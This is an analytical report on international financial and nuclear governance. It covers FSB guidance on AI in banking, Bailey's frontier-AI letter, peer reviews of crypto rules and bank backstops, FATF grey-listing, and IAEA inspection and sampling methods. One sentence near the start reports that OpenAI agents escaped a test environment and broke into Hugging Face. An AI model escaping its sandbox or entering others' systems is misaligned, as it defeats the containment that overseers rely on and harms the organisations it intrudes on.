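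It is hard to tell how much of this came from the consultation. The FSB cited the feedback, firms' growing interest in agents, and the particular risks agents carry. In July, while the comment period was open, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

Voluntary practices can still affect what banks do. The law firm Skadden thought the draft was likely to influence supervisors and advised financial firms to compare their own arrangements with it (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). A bank examiner who wants to know what good oversight of AI looks like now has a text that authorities from 24 countries and territories have approved. Law firms have an interest in telling clients that new guidance matters, but the advice is sensible, because a bank that ignored the practices and then suffered an AI failure would have to explain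 why it had ignored them.

### The August 2026 letter and the limits of the mandate

The 12 practices are guidance for financial firms on using AI, not for AI companies on building or releasing it. When it published the draft, the FSB (2026) said it had not designed the practices for the recent risks from frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), although some of the practices would help.

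Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, addressed those risks in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, published on 31 August 2026. His most immediate concern was cyberattacks. Frontier AI might change their speed, scale and cost enough to damage confidence in markets everywhere, and many financial firms depend on the same few technology suppliers. He wanted firms to be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning empty machines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026).

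He also looked beyond finance, writing that steps to support the safe release of models around the world "should in my view be a priority" (quoted in Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). He argued that AI "will not respect national borders", so weak law or poor cyber defences in one country could harm others.

The request about the release of models went to governments. The FSB (2026) promised less for its own next steps, saying in its press release that it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". As chair, Bailey could draw attention to the problem, but he had no committee that could write a release standard and expect members to apply it.

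The FSB could try to set a standard for releasing AI models on a generous reading of Article 2(3), because unsafe models may threaten financial stability and no international standard-setter for finance covers their release. However, most of its members could not enforce such a standard at home. A central bank can tell a bank to test its defences or to stop depending on a single supplier, but in most countries it has no power to tell an AI developer to delay a model. The finance ministers and central bank governors who read the letter would mostly have to pass its request on to colleagues. Whether a separate body with different members could do better is an open question.

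### Why some subjects produce standards and others do not

The FSB developed its standard for loss-absorbing capacity under unusually favourable conditions. After 2008 the G20 governments all wanted to avoid another round of bank rescues, and their leaders backed the work. National regulators already had power over the banks, and banks were already reporting their risk-weighted assets and leverage exposure using the Basel Committee's definitions. The FSB could therefore state its standard as a percentage of figures that every supervisor knew how to check.

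AI in finance meets most of these conditions. The regulators exist, and in 2026 the work had political support from the United States, whose central bank also supplied the committee's chair. Bowman described the final report in advance as "a US G20 deliverable", and the FSB finished it four months after the draft. But there is no common measure of a bank's exposure to AI, equivalent to risk-weighted assets, and until there is one, the FSB may be able to agree on little more than a list of good practices.

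The FSB's climate work shows how its policy-making can stall when a major backer withdraws. In July 2025 the FSB presented a new plan for this work but paused further policy-making amid a retreat by the United States, according to a news report carried by radio station 106.5 The Buzz. The FSB (2025) said it would instead concentrate on coordination, sharing information and analysis. Poor climate data may also have contributed to the pause, but the regulators and their powers over banks had not changed.

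The FSB may set fewer new standards. In October 2025 Bailey wrote to the G20 that the FSB was shifting its focus from developing policy to monitoring and supporting the reforms members had already agreed. An interim review published with his letter found that members had not carried out those reforms fully, on time or consistently.

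## How the Financial Stability Board gets its standards carried out

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) cannot force its members to do what they have agreed. Its peer reviews carry a notice that its decisions "shall not be binding". As an association under Swiss law, it can sign contracts, but it has no authority over any country's banking rules. Banks still follow many rules that began as FSB or Basel standards, because parliaments and regulators have written those standards into domestic law.

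### From a promise to a national rule

Under Article 6 of the Charter of the Financial Stability Board, members commit to implement standards, keep their financial sectors open and transparent, undergo periodic peer reviews and take part in monitoring. A finance ministry that ignores a standard therefore has to answer questions about it from officials it will meet again at the next Plenary.

How quickly a standard becomes law depends on which national authority has to act. A banking regulator with the power to set capital ratios can adopt a new ratio itself. If existing law does not cover an activity, parliament has to pass a new law, which the officials who agreed to the standard in Basel can only propose. The FSB's *Thematic Review on FSB Global Regulatory Framework for Crypto-asset Activities* (2025) describes both kinds of response to crypto-assets. Singapore brought crypto firms under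 its payments law, while the EU wrote a new regulation for them. That regulation applies directly throughout the EU, but each member state has to choose a supervisor and give it powers. Poland was still working on the necessary law in 2025.

The FSB's Standing Committee on Standards Implementation monitors how members carry out the standards and reports to the Plenary. Its main tool is peer review. A thematic review covers one subject across the membership, while a country review covers one member, often on a narrow subject. Recent country reviews of the Netherlands and Spain dealt with cyber resilience, according to the FSB's *Peer Review Reports* page. In a thematic review, the FSB publishes terms of reference, a team collects answers to a questionnaire and drafts a report, and the committee discusses the draft before publication.

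Publication is meant to embarrass governments that have fallen behind. The FSB also reports to the G20 on how well members are keeping their commitments, so a country's president or prime minister can learn that its central bank has failed to act. This pressure depends on the leaders' interest in the subject, which was intense in 2009 and has faded since.

Under the Charter, peer reviewers are to draw on the Financial Sector Assessment Program, in which IMF and World Bank staff examine a country's financial system and its supervision. The program also assesses countries outside the FSB. If such a country later borrows from the IMF, the loan conditions may include financial reforms, which is about the closest the process comes to compulsion. A country with no say in a standard can therefore come under more pressure to adopt it than a rich member that helped write it.

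Markets may also add some pressure. Banks publish their capital ratios, so investors can see which banks are weak and charge them more to borrow. Regulators deciding whether to admit a foreign bank usually want to know that its home country supervises it to international standards. But both pressures fall mainly on banks. An FSB peer review probably changes few investors' minds about a country.

### The crypto-asset framework

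In July 2023 the FSB published two sets of recommendations at the request of the G20, then under India's presidency. One set covers crypto-assets in general and the firms that trade or hold them for customers. The other covers global stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually against the US dollar. Both follow the principle that the same activity with the same risk should face the same regulation, whatever technology a firm uses.

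The FSB promised to check progress by the end of 2025, and South Africa's G20 presidency asked to see the results. Arthur Yuen of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority led a review team of 12 officials from national authorities, the European Central Bank, the IMF and the World Bank. They relied mainly on a questionnaire to governments, but also took public comments and held two roundtables. The team placed each jurisdiction at one of five stages, counting the EU and its members as one jurisdiction. Ten jurisdictions outside the FSB took part voluntarily. The table shows where jurisdictions stood in August 2025, with separate figures for FSB members.

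| Stage | Crypto-assets: all 28 | FSB members (18) | Stablecoins: all 29 | FSB members (19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No framework | 6 | 4 | 11 | 8 |
| Partial rules | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Plans under public discussion | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Framework proposed | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Framework final | 11 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Two years after the recommendations, only a third of the FSB members in the review had final rules for crypto-assets, compared with half of the non-members. The non-members were volunteers, so they were probably more eager than average. Still, there is no sign in these figures that the promise in Article 6 made members move faster.

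The count of 11 final frameworks also overstates the FSB's influence. Japan changed its law in 2016, and Bermuda and Thailand passed theirs in 2018, years before the FSB made its recommendations. However, the "no framework" group includes China and Saudi Arabia, which ban crypto-asset activities, and a ban may deal with the risk if the authorities can enforce it.

The reviewers assessed how far governments had got in adopting rules, but did not assess whether the rules worked. They warned that even final frameworks seldom matched the recommendations in full. Many left out riskier activities such as lending, borrowing and margin trading (trading with borrowed money). The EU's regulation, for example, does not cover crypto lending. Rules for stablecoin issuers often lacked adequate capital buffers or plans for an issuer's failure. Supervision and enforcement lagged behind rule-writing, and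 secrecy and privacy laws made it harder for authorities to share information across borders. The FSB warned that differences between frameworks encourage regulatory arbitrage, in which firms move to wherever the rules are weakest.

The United States did not answer the FSB's peer review questionnaire. It was passing a stablecoin law and rewriting its wider policy at the time, which is a reasonable explanation. The review team worked from public documents instead and left the country out of its crypto-asset count. Tokens tied to the dollar make up most of the stablecoin market, yet the FSB had no means of making the United States reply. This shows how much peer review depends on the goodwill of the countries reviewed.

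The report ends with eight recommendations, none of which has a deadline. Five are mainly for governments, which should check that their plans amount to full implementation, close the gaps, collect better data and cooperate more across borders.

### What a country review adds: Türkiye

The reviewers in 2025 counted Türkiye's crypto-asset framework as final because a law passed in 2024 had put crypto firms under the country's Capital Markets Board. Türkiye had no framework for stablecoins.

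In November 2026 the FSB published a country review that called on Türkiye to strengthen its rules for both, according to Euronews' *FSB* (2026). A country that the table puts at the last stage on crypto-assets can therefore still be told a year later that its rules need work. Crypto regulation also matters more in Türkiye than in most places. Medyascope's *FSB, 200 milyar dolarlık kripto piyasası için Türkiye’yi uyardı* (2026) put the Turkish crypto market at $200 billion, which probably refers to a year's transactions rather than holdings.

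Any further action is now up to the Turkish authorities. The Capital Markets Board can tighten the rules for firms it already supervises, but a full regime for stablecoins may need another law. The FSB can ask about progress, and its next thematic review may show whether there has been any, but it cannot fine Türkiye or limit its banks' business abroad. A review like this probably helps officials who already want to act the most, because they can show its outside opinion to a reluctant minister or parliament.

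### Basel III and the waiting game

The crypto recommendations are hard to carry out because they are recent and many governments had to start from nothing. Bank regulation should be easier, and in some respects it has been. Most jurisdictions have brought their laws on failing banks into line with the FSB's 12 "Key Attributes", its standard for such laws, according to PostTrade 360's *FSB rounds up 2025 with latest resolution report*. The FSB still described progress as "evident but uneven".

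The interim review of October 2025 covered all the main reforms since the financial crisis, including Basel III, the Basel Committee's rules on bank capital and liquidity. It found that implementation was incomplete, late and inconsistent. This was awkward because the FSB and the standard-setting bodies had been monitoring the reforms all along, as A&O Shearman's *FSB issues letter and G20 implementation monitoring review interim report* points out. Their monitoring had revealed the gaps but had not closed them. The FSB left the reasons for the gaps to the second phase of the review and published the final report in October 2026, according to the Bank of Japan's *金融安定理事会による「G20金融規制改革の実施モニタリングレビュー：2026年報告書」の公表について* (2026).

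The Basel Committee agreed the last part of Basel III in December 2017, mainly to limit how far banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own risk models. Governments were to apply it from January 2022, but the committee postponed that by a year because of the pandemic. The EU applied most of it in January 2025 but postponed the rules on trading risks to 2027. Britain postponed its start to January 2027. In the United States, regulators did not publish a draft until July 2023, and they began rewriting it after fierce opposition from the banks.

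Both the EU and Britain cited uncertainty about the American rules as a reason for waiting. Neither wanted its banks to have to hold more capital than their competitors in New York. A common standard is meant to remove this fear, but only works if everyone adopts it at about the same time. Once one large member delays, the others have a reason to delay too, and a peer review that records everyone's delay may reassure them that others are also late.

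### Credit Suisse: a standard in use

A government can also adopt a standard and then decide not to use it, as Switzerland did with Credit Suisse. The bank was on the FSB's list of the most important global banks, and the Swiss authorities had planned for its failure following FSB standards, with losses falling first on shareholders and then on holders of loss-absorbing debt.

When customers pulled their money out of Credit Suisse in March 2023, the Swiss government instead arranged for UBS, the country's other giant bank, to buy it for about 3 billion francs. Holders of one especially risky type of bond lost about 16 billion francs, but the authorities imposed no losses on the main layer of loss-absorbing debt. The state promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses and guaranteed up to 100 billion francs of central bank loans. UBS gave up these guarantees in August 2023, and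 taxpayers lost nothing, although they had carried a large risk for five months.

The FSB reviewed the episode later that year and concluded that the official plan had been a workable alternative. This may be right, since the debt existed and the plan was ready. But the Swiss officials had both options during a panic and chose the one that needed public guarantees. They had complied with the standards on paper but weren't confident enough in the plan to use it. Converting a global bank's debt into shares over a weekend raises legal questions in every country where investors hold that debt, and nobody had tried it on a bank of this size.

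The rescue also made the next one harder. *Big banks could be sidelined from future rescue deals* (Clancy, 2025) reported, from an interview with the FSB, that the largest banks might already be too big to absorb another. Since then the FSB has set up a task force on how to carry out such debt conversions and published a paper on selling all or part of a failing bank, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB 2025 resolution report*. The head of the EU's authority for failing banks thinks regulators are better prepared for the next Credit Suisse (Bautzer, 2026, *Regulators better prepared for next Credit Suisse, says SRB head*).

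Even a bank with fresh capital can run out of cash if depositors do not trust it, so the FSB's policies require a public "backstop", a source of temporary loans that the authorities can use as a last resort. In February 2026 the FSB's *Thematic Peer Review on Public Sector Backstop Funding Mechanisms* (2026) set out plans to check whether members had a backstop. The results came out in October, a decade after the FSB published its principles on the subject.

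This review was much blunter than the one on crypto-assets. The FSB graded 19 jurisdictions and found only the United States, Britain, Japan and Hong Kong fully compliant, as reported in Caixin's *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制 多地获“重大不合规”评级* (2026). China's two rescue funds were below their target size, and the central bank had not finished the arrangements for lending to one of them.

The EU's banking union was graded "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade and the same as Türkiye and Saudi Arabia. Its rescue fund could not show that it had enough money for the failure of a large bank. Nordea alone is nine times the size of the fund (Colliander, 2026, *EU:s krisfond får underbetyg*). The finance ministers did what they could to keep their promise. Euro-area governments signed a treaty change in 2021 to give the fund a backstop, but every country had to ratify it, and the Italian parliament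 voted against it in December 2023.

*FSB'den 19 ülkeye uyarı* (Oral, 2026) reported that the FSB urged governments to act before another bank fails. Schindler, the FSB's secretary general, made the same case in an interview with Wood about the gaps (*Q&A*, 2026). It is too early to tell whether the grades will prompt anyone to act.

### The Financial Action Task Force and its lists

A body can have no legal force and still make non-compliance expensive. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now also covers the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. Like the FSB, it issues soft law, in the form of 40 recommendations, and its members review each other. The main difference lies in what happens after a bad review:

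1. Assessors examine a country's laws and, separately, how well they work in practice, following a published method.
2. A country with poor results normally has a year to fix the main problems.
3. If it makes too little progress, FATF agrees an action plan with the government and puts the country on a public "grey list". The government then reports on its progress at regular intervals.
4. When the country has completed the plan, assessors visit to confirm this and FATF takes it off the list.
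5. The worst cases go on a "black list". FATF asks all countries to apply stricter checks to business with them and, for the most serious, to take countermeasures.

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from a 2021 IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, in which Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country went on the grey list. For an economy of $100 billion, that would be $7.6 billion, and even half that amount would concern a finance minister. The exact size is uncertain because countries on the list often have other troubles that put investors off, and statistical methods can only partly separate those effects from the effect of listing.

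The pressure on a country listed by FATF comes from banks in other countries. They check its customers more closely or drop them, because their own governments may fine them heavily for handling criminal money. FATF's non-binding standards therefore take effect through binding laws in other countries. The FSB has no equivalent, since a bank in Frankfurt, for example, runs no legal risk by dealing with a country whose rescue fund is too small.

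Türkiye has dealt with both bodies. FATF put it on the grey list in October 2021 for poor supervision of banks, real estate and other sectors, and removed it in June 2024, according to Daily Sabah (2025). In late 2023 the finance minister, Mehmet Şimşek, had named crypto-assets as the last technical point to settle with FATF, and parliament passed the crypto law the month Türkiye left the list. A year later, the FSB counted that law as a final framework. The FSB's recommendations may have influenced the law's content, but the grey list better explains its timing.

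The government still watches FATF closely. In September 2026 the finance ministry announced that Türkiye faced no risk of returning to the gray list, after assessors found it compliant or largely compliant with 38 of the 40 recommendations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ministry rules out gray-list risk after FATF review*. But the assessors rated the country's effectiveness only "moderate" in eight of 11 areas. The threat of listing appears to change laws faster than it changes how they are applied.

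The crypto review offers some wider evidence that governments attend first to rules that carry a penalty for non-compliance. Most first applied money-laundering rules to crypto firms, then consumer protection, and dealt thoroughly with financial stability only later. Timing could also explain this order, since FATF extended its standards to crypto-assets several years before the FSB made its recommendations.

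The FSB would find it difficult to copy the grey lists. Being on a grey list puts pressure on a country when most of its trading partners are not on it. Only four of 19 jurisdictions fully met the standard on bank backstops, and China and the euro area were among those that fell well short. Foreign banks could hardly shun both. Large members would also have to agree to a penalty that might soon apply to them.

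### Is the FSB working?

In his July 2026 speech on the shifting consensus, published by the FSB, Schindler denied that cooperation had collapsed. He argued that it should hold up better in finance than in trade or security because markets move risk to wherever the rules are weakest, so an open economy that acts alone will probably import or export trouble. As evidence of members' willingness to work, he noted that 29 jurisdictions had accepted the FSB's invitation to write national plans for faster and cheaper cross-border payments.

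Karen Petrou had taken a much harsher view in late 2024, in a column for FedFin, the Washington consultancy she runs. She argued that the G20 had wanted to end taxpayer bailouts, yet governments rescued markets in 2020 and banks in 2023. She credited the FSB for its work on failing banks and for spotting the risks in investment funds and other lenders outside the banking system, but said it had mostly responded to those risks by holding meetings and asking for more data. She blamed its unwillingness to upset major members and its habit of listening only to national authorities and big financial firms. She hoped the FSB would issue clear warnings and properly test the effects of its proposals, and did not want it abolished.

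Schindler's evidence is mostly about activity. In the same speech, he defined success as steady progress on agreed priorities, with implementation that is "consistent and credible", but the FSB's interim review had already found implementation inconsistent. The payments work has the same weakness. In November 2026, the FSB said in *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* that further progress depends on what governments and companies do, so the 29 plans are still only commitments.

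Petrou is right about the bailouts, and the crypto review supports her complaint about lofty principles. Her charge that the FSB is timid is less convincing. Its standard on loss-absorbing capacity set exact percentages for the world's largest banks, and in October 2026 it gave poor grades to China and the EU, two of its most powerful members. She also blames the FSB too much, because a bolder recommendation would not have got the euro-area treaty through the Italian parliament or persuaded American banks to accept Basel III.

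On this record, the FSB is good at producing common texts and increasingly frank about who has not followed them, but it has little influence over governments that find compliance burdensome. The next test of Schindler's argument may come from the FSB's 2026 programme, which includes a survey of members' efforts to "modernise" financial regulation, according to JD Supra's *FSB 2026 Work Programme*. Modernising can mean removing outdated rules or loosening the ones that members adopted after 2008. If the largest members loosen those rules together, they will still be cooperating in Schindler's sense.

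## How the IAEA inspects states and what follows a breach

Unlike the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the IAEA can send its own staff into a country's nuclear plants to measure what is there and compare it with what the government has reported. If a government agrees to these inspections but later keeps the inspectors out, the IAEA can withdraw its help and the country's membership rights. Any heavier penalty has to come from the UN Security Council or other governments.

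### Where the right to inspect comes from

The Statute gave the agency only a limited right to inspect, and later instruments widened that right in stages. The table draws on the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The INFCIRC numbers refer to the agency's information circulars.

| Instrument | Date | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 1957 | Authority to run safeguards | Everything that states do not submit |
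| Item-specific agreement (INFCIRC/66) | 1965 | Standard terms for inspecting particular plants, materials or equipment | Whatever else the state has or builds |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | In force 1970 | A duty on states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material | The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and states that do not join |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153) | 1971 | Detailed rules on reports, records and inspections | Routine access beyond agreed points at declared sites |
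| Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) | 1997 | More information, short-notice access to more places, environmental samples | States that choose not to sign |

Each state in the NPT has to conclude its own inspection agreement with the IAEA, based on *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972). Under the older, item-specific agreements, a country could import a reactor, accept inspectors there and build an uninspected copy next door. The NPT agreements are comprehensive, so they cover both reactors.

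A comprehensive safeguards agreement applies to all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, but on routine visits inspectors have access only to agreed "strategic points" and accounting records. To go elsewhere, they need a special inspection, which requires consultation with the state.

The Additional Protocol narrows this gap. A state that has one must give the agency access to more locations, normally at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a site can ask to see another building there at two hours' notice or, in exceptional cases, less. The state can request "managed access" to protect commercial or sensitive information, for example by covering equipment, but the inspectors must still be able to do their work.

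Several states remain partly or wholly outside this system. The NPT recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They do not have to accept inspections, but each has offered the agency a list of civilian plants or materials that it can choose to inspect. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and the agency inspects only particular facilities there. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In practice, none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has to open all its civilian nuclear material to inspectors.

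Countries with very little nuclear material used to get an exemption too. Under a protocol dating from 1974, they did not have to send an opening inventory or admit inspectors. In 2005 the Board of Governors recognised this as a weakness and adopted stricter terms, but these apply to a country with the old protocol only if it agrees.

### What states got in return

Governments accepted inspection as part of a bargain that began with safeguards on the agency's own projects. In 1977 the Board applied the same principle to technical assistance in sensitive areas. A scientist's visiting fellowship normally requires no safeguards unless it would contribute substantially to a sensitive project.

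The NPT greatly expanded the bargain. Article IV gives members a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear equipment, materials and information. Under Article III, a member may not sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards. A country that wanted to buy a reactor therefore had a practical reason to admit inspectors. The nuclear powers also promised in Article VI to negotiate on disarmament, and many other states complain that the nuclear powers have not kept that promise.

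In 1967 Japan and the European Community countries without nuclear weapons opposed a treaty that would subject only states like them to inspection, according to the US Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Application of Safeguards in the United States*. They feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. In response, the United States offered to open its civilian plants to inspection, but the agreement to do so did not enter into force until December 1980.

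Some states wanted assurance about their neighbours, and for them technical help was probably not the main attraction. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals with advanced nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency to inspect each other, and only later joined the NPT. Technical help also loses its value as an incentive once a country can build what it needs itself.

The IAEA took forty years to build its inspection powers. The safeguards rules of 1961 covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat. The Board extended them to larger reactors in 1964, to plants that extract plutonium from used fuel in 1966, and to fuel factories in 1968. Comprehensive agreements followed in 1971, fourteen years after the agency was founded. The Additional Protocol came in 1997, after the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq.

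### Inside an inspection

To begin the inspection process, the state sends the agency the design of each of its nuclear plants and an initial list of its nuclear material, then reports every later change. Governments once had to send a preliminary design only 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant. Since a reform in 1992, the agency has asked for it as soon as the government decides to build, so that inspectors can plan their measurements before construction starts.

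The agency plans its checks around the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235, the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The figures allow for losses in manufacture, but they are not especially cautious, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

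The IAEA also estimates how long a state with the necessary facilities ready would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. The estimates are 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for pure uranium compounds, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The shorter the time, the more often inspectors need to check the material.

#### The material balance

At least once in each accounting period, the operator takes stock. Inspectors then compare the stock with the accounts, using this equation:

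**MUF = PB + X − Y − PE**

- MUF is the "material unaccounted for".
- PB is the stock at the beginning of the period.
- X is everything added, such as deliveries.
- Y is everything removed, such as shipments.
- PE is the stock at the end.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg and ends with 507 kg. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 500 + 300 − 290 − 507 = 3 kg. At a reactor, where the fuel comes in countable pieces, any figure other than zero needs an explanation. A plant that handles powders or liquids will almost always have some difference, because instruments are imprecise and material sticks to pipes. The inspectors have to decide whether these causes could explain the full 3 kg.

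At a large plant, the normal measurement error can be as big as the amount inspectors are looking for. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% (one standard deviation) at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. If the plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, that error is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. Inspectors who raised the alarm at two standard deviations, or 16 kg, would catch a diversion of 8 kg only about one time in six, and would get a false alarm in about one year out of 20. More frequent stocktaking helps, but accounting alone cannot give much assurance at such a plant.

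#### Seals and cameras

Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved nuclear material between inspections. If the seal on a container the IAEA has already measured is intact, inspectors do not have to measure it again. Power reactors often run for 18 months between refuellings, and a seal can replace checks of the fuel inside during that time. If someone breaks the seals or switches off the cameras, the agency loses what it calls "continuity of knowledge", and inspectors may have to measure everything again.

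#### How many items to check

A store may hold far more containers than inspectors can measure, so they pick some at random. The IAEA calculates the number with this formula:

**n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))**

- n is the number of containers to check, rounded up.
- N is the number of containers in the store.
- β is the chance of missing a diversion that the agency is willing to accept.
- d is the smallest number of containers that a state would have to empty to obtain the amount the agency is worried about. It equals that amount divided by the contents of one container, rounded up.

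If a store has 1,000 containers that should each hold 1 kg of uranium-235, a state that wanted 25 kg would have to empty 25 of them, so d is 25. If the agency accepts a 5% chance of missing this, β^(1/d) is 0.05^(1/25), or about 0.887. The agency would need to check 1,000 × (1 − 0.887), or 113 containers.

If inspectors check 113 containers out of 1,000, each empty one has an 88.7% chance of going unchecked. The diversion stays hidden only if all 25 go unchecked, and the chance of that is roughly 0.887 to the power of 25, or 5%. To reduce the risk to 1%, the inspectors would have to check 169.

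The state could instead take half the contents of 50 containers. With more faulty containers to find, inspectors would need only 59 checks, but their instruments would have to be able to tell a half-full container from a full one. Inspectors therefore combine quick checks of many items with precise measurements of a few. This method works because uranium and plutonium can be weighed and counted, and it is unclear whether AI has anything comparable.

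#### Measurement and evaluation

Inspectors take some measurements on the spot. Detectors can identify uranium or plutonium inside a closed container by its radiation, and a special viewer can pick up the blue glow of used fuel stored in water. Inspectors also send samples to the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, or to approved laboratories in member states. They wipe surfaces with cloths too, because a laboratory can analyse single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. A particle of highly enriched uranium would be hard for a state to explain if it had said the plant made only reactor fuel.

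Analysts in Vienna compare the results with the state's reports and with other information, such as satellite images. If the state has an Additional Protocol and the analysts find nothing suspicious, they may conclude that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The IAEA first reached this "broader conclusion" about a country in 1999. Without a protocol, it can conclude only that the state's declared material remains in peaceful use.

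The inspected state keeps some control over inspections and can object to an individual inspector. It normally gets a week's notice of a routine inspection, or 24 hours at plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, although the agency can make some visits unannounced. Routine inspections of a reactor may not exceed 50 inspector-days a year. These limits reassured governments that worried about disruption and industrial spying, but they also help a state that wants to cheat.

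### From a finding to the Security Council

Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes it to the Board of Governors. The Board then decides whether the state has failed to comply, which does not require proof that anyone is building a bomb. Under Article 19 of the standard agreement, the Board can also act if the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. Otherwise, a state that blocks inspectors would benefit from the lack of evidence.

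The Board must report non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly, according to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna. In practice, the Board's members choose when to report. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026) calls the report a "mandatory obligation" but also says the Board repeatedly delayed it to give Iran more time. Delay can leave room for diplomacy, but it also makes a technical finding look like something to bargain with, which strengthens the complaint that the Board acts politically.

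VCDNP counted six cases of non-compliance up to 2022, in Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. That is a small number for a system that covers most of the world, but it includes only the breaches that came to light. Romania and Libya had admitted their breaches, and the Board reported them to the UN Security Council mainly for information. In 2011 the Board reported Syria over a suspected secret reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007, and the Council took no action.

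The Security Council, unlike the IAEA, can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. A sanctions resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). The permanent members are the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. An ally of any of them can break its agreement with less fear of UN sanctions, because that member can veto them.

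### Iraq: a programme that inspectors did not see

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1972. During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its declared research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the nuclear material there in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors had no routine access to those buildings, and the agency did not ask for a special inspection.

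The declared material was at risk too. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb. Inspectors came about every six months, so Iraq hoped to finish most of the work between visits. The Gulf War interrupted the programme in January 1991.

The safeguards system therefore failed to detect the programme. Inspectors uncovered its full extent only after Iraq's defeat, when the ceasefire terms in Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to let them go anywhere. The Board found Iraq in breach of its agreement in July 1991.

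Enforcement in Iraq was unusually strong. The permanent members of the Security Council agreed, Iraq was already under sanctions, and the United States and its allies had just shown that they would use force. Over the next few years, the IAEA destroyed or removed what remained of Iraq's nuclear programme. But this success depended on a war fought for another reason, and the sanctions caused great hardship to ordinary Iraqis. Better inspection did not prevent the next war. In early 2003 the agency reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States and Britain invaded anyway and found no such programme.

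The discovery in 1991 changed how the agency worked. The Board confirmed in 1992 that it could demand special inspections at undeclared sites, and in 1993 the agency began a reform that led to the Additional Protocol. Besides checking that a state's declaration was correct, inspectors now had to check that it was complete, which is much harder to establish.

### North Korea: caught early, never stopped

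North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so it might have had much more. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites that might hold waste from this work.

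In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused and, in March, gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires for withdrawal. The agency had detected the breach in less than a year, and on 1 April its Board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council.

The Council responded weakly. In May it called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions, and China still abstained. North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it removed the fuel from its main reactor without letting inspectors take measurements that could have shown how much plutonium it had made, and then left the IAEA.

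A deal with the United States in October 1994 halted the plutonium programme. North Korea froze its reactor and the plant that separated plutonium in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, and inspectors monitored the freeze. As in the earlier bargain, North Korea received help in return for inspection, but on much more generous terms. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, arguing that it had only one day's notice left to serve.

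The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after the country tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and five more tests followed. In March 2024 a Russian veto ended monitoring of those sanctions by UN experts, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal* (2026). Faster detection would have changed little, since China did not want to push its neighbour towards collapse and any military attack would have endangered Seoul.

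### Iran: a finding, two wars and a veto

Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement has been in force since 15 May 1974, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974). In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors then established that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years. The Board found Iran in breach in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. This time Russia and China agreed to the referral. The Council told Iran to stop enriching uranium and, when it did not, passed several sanctions resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

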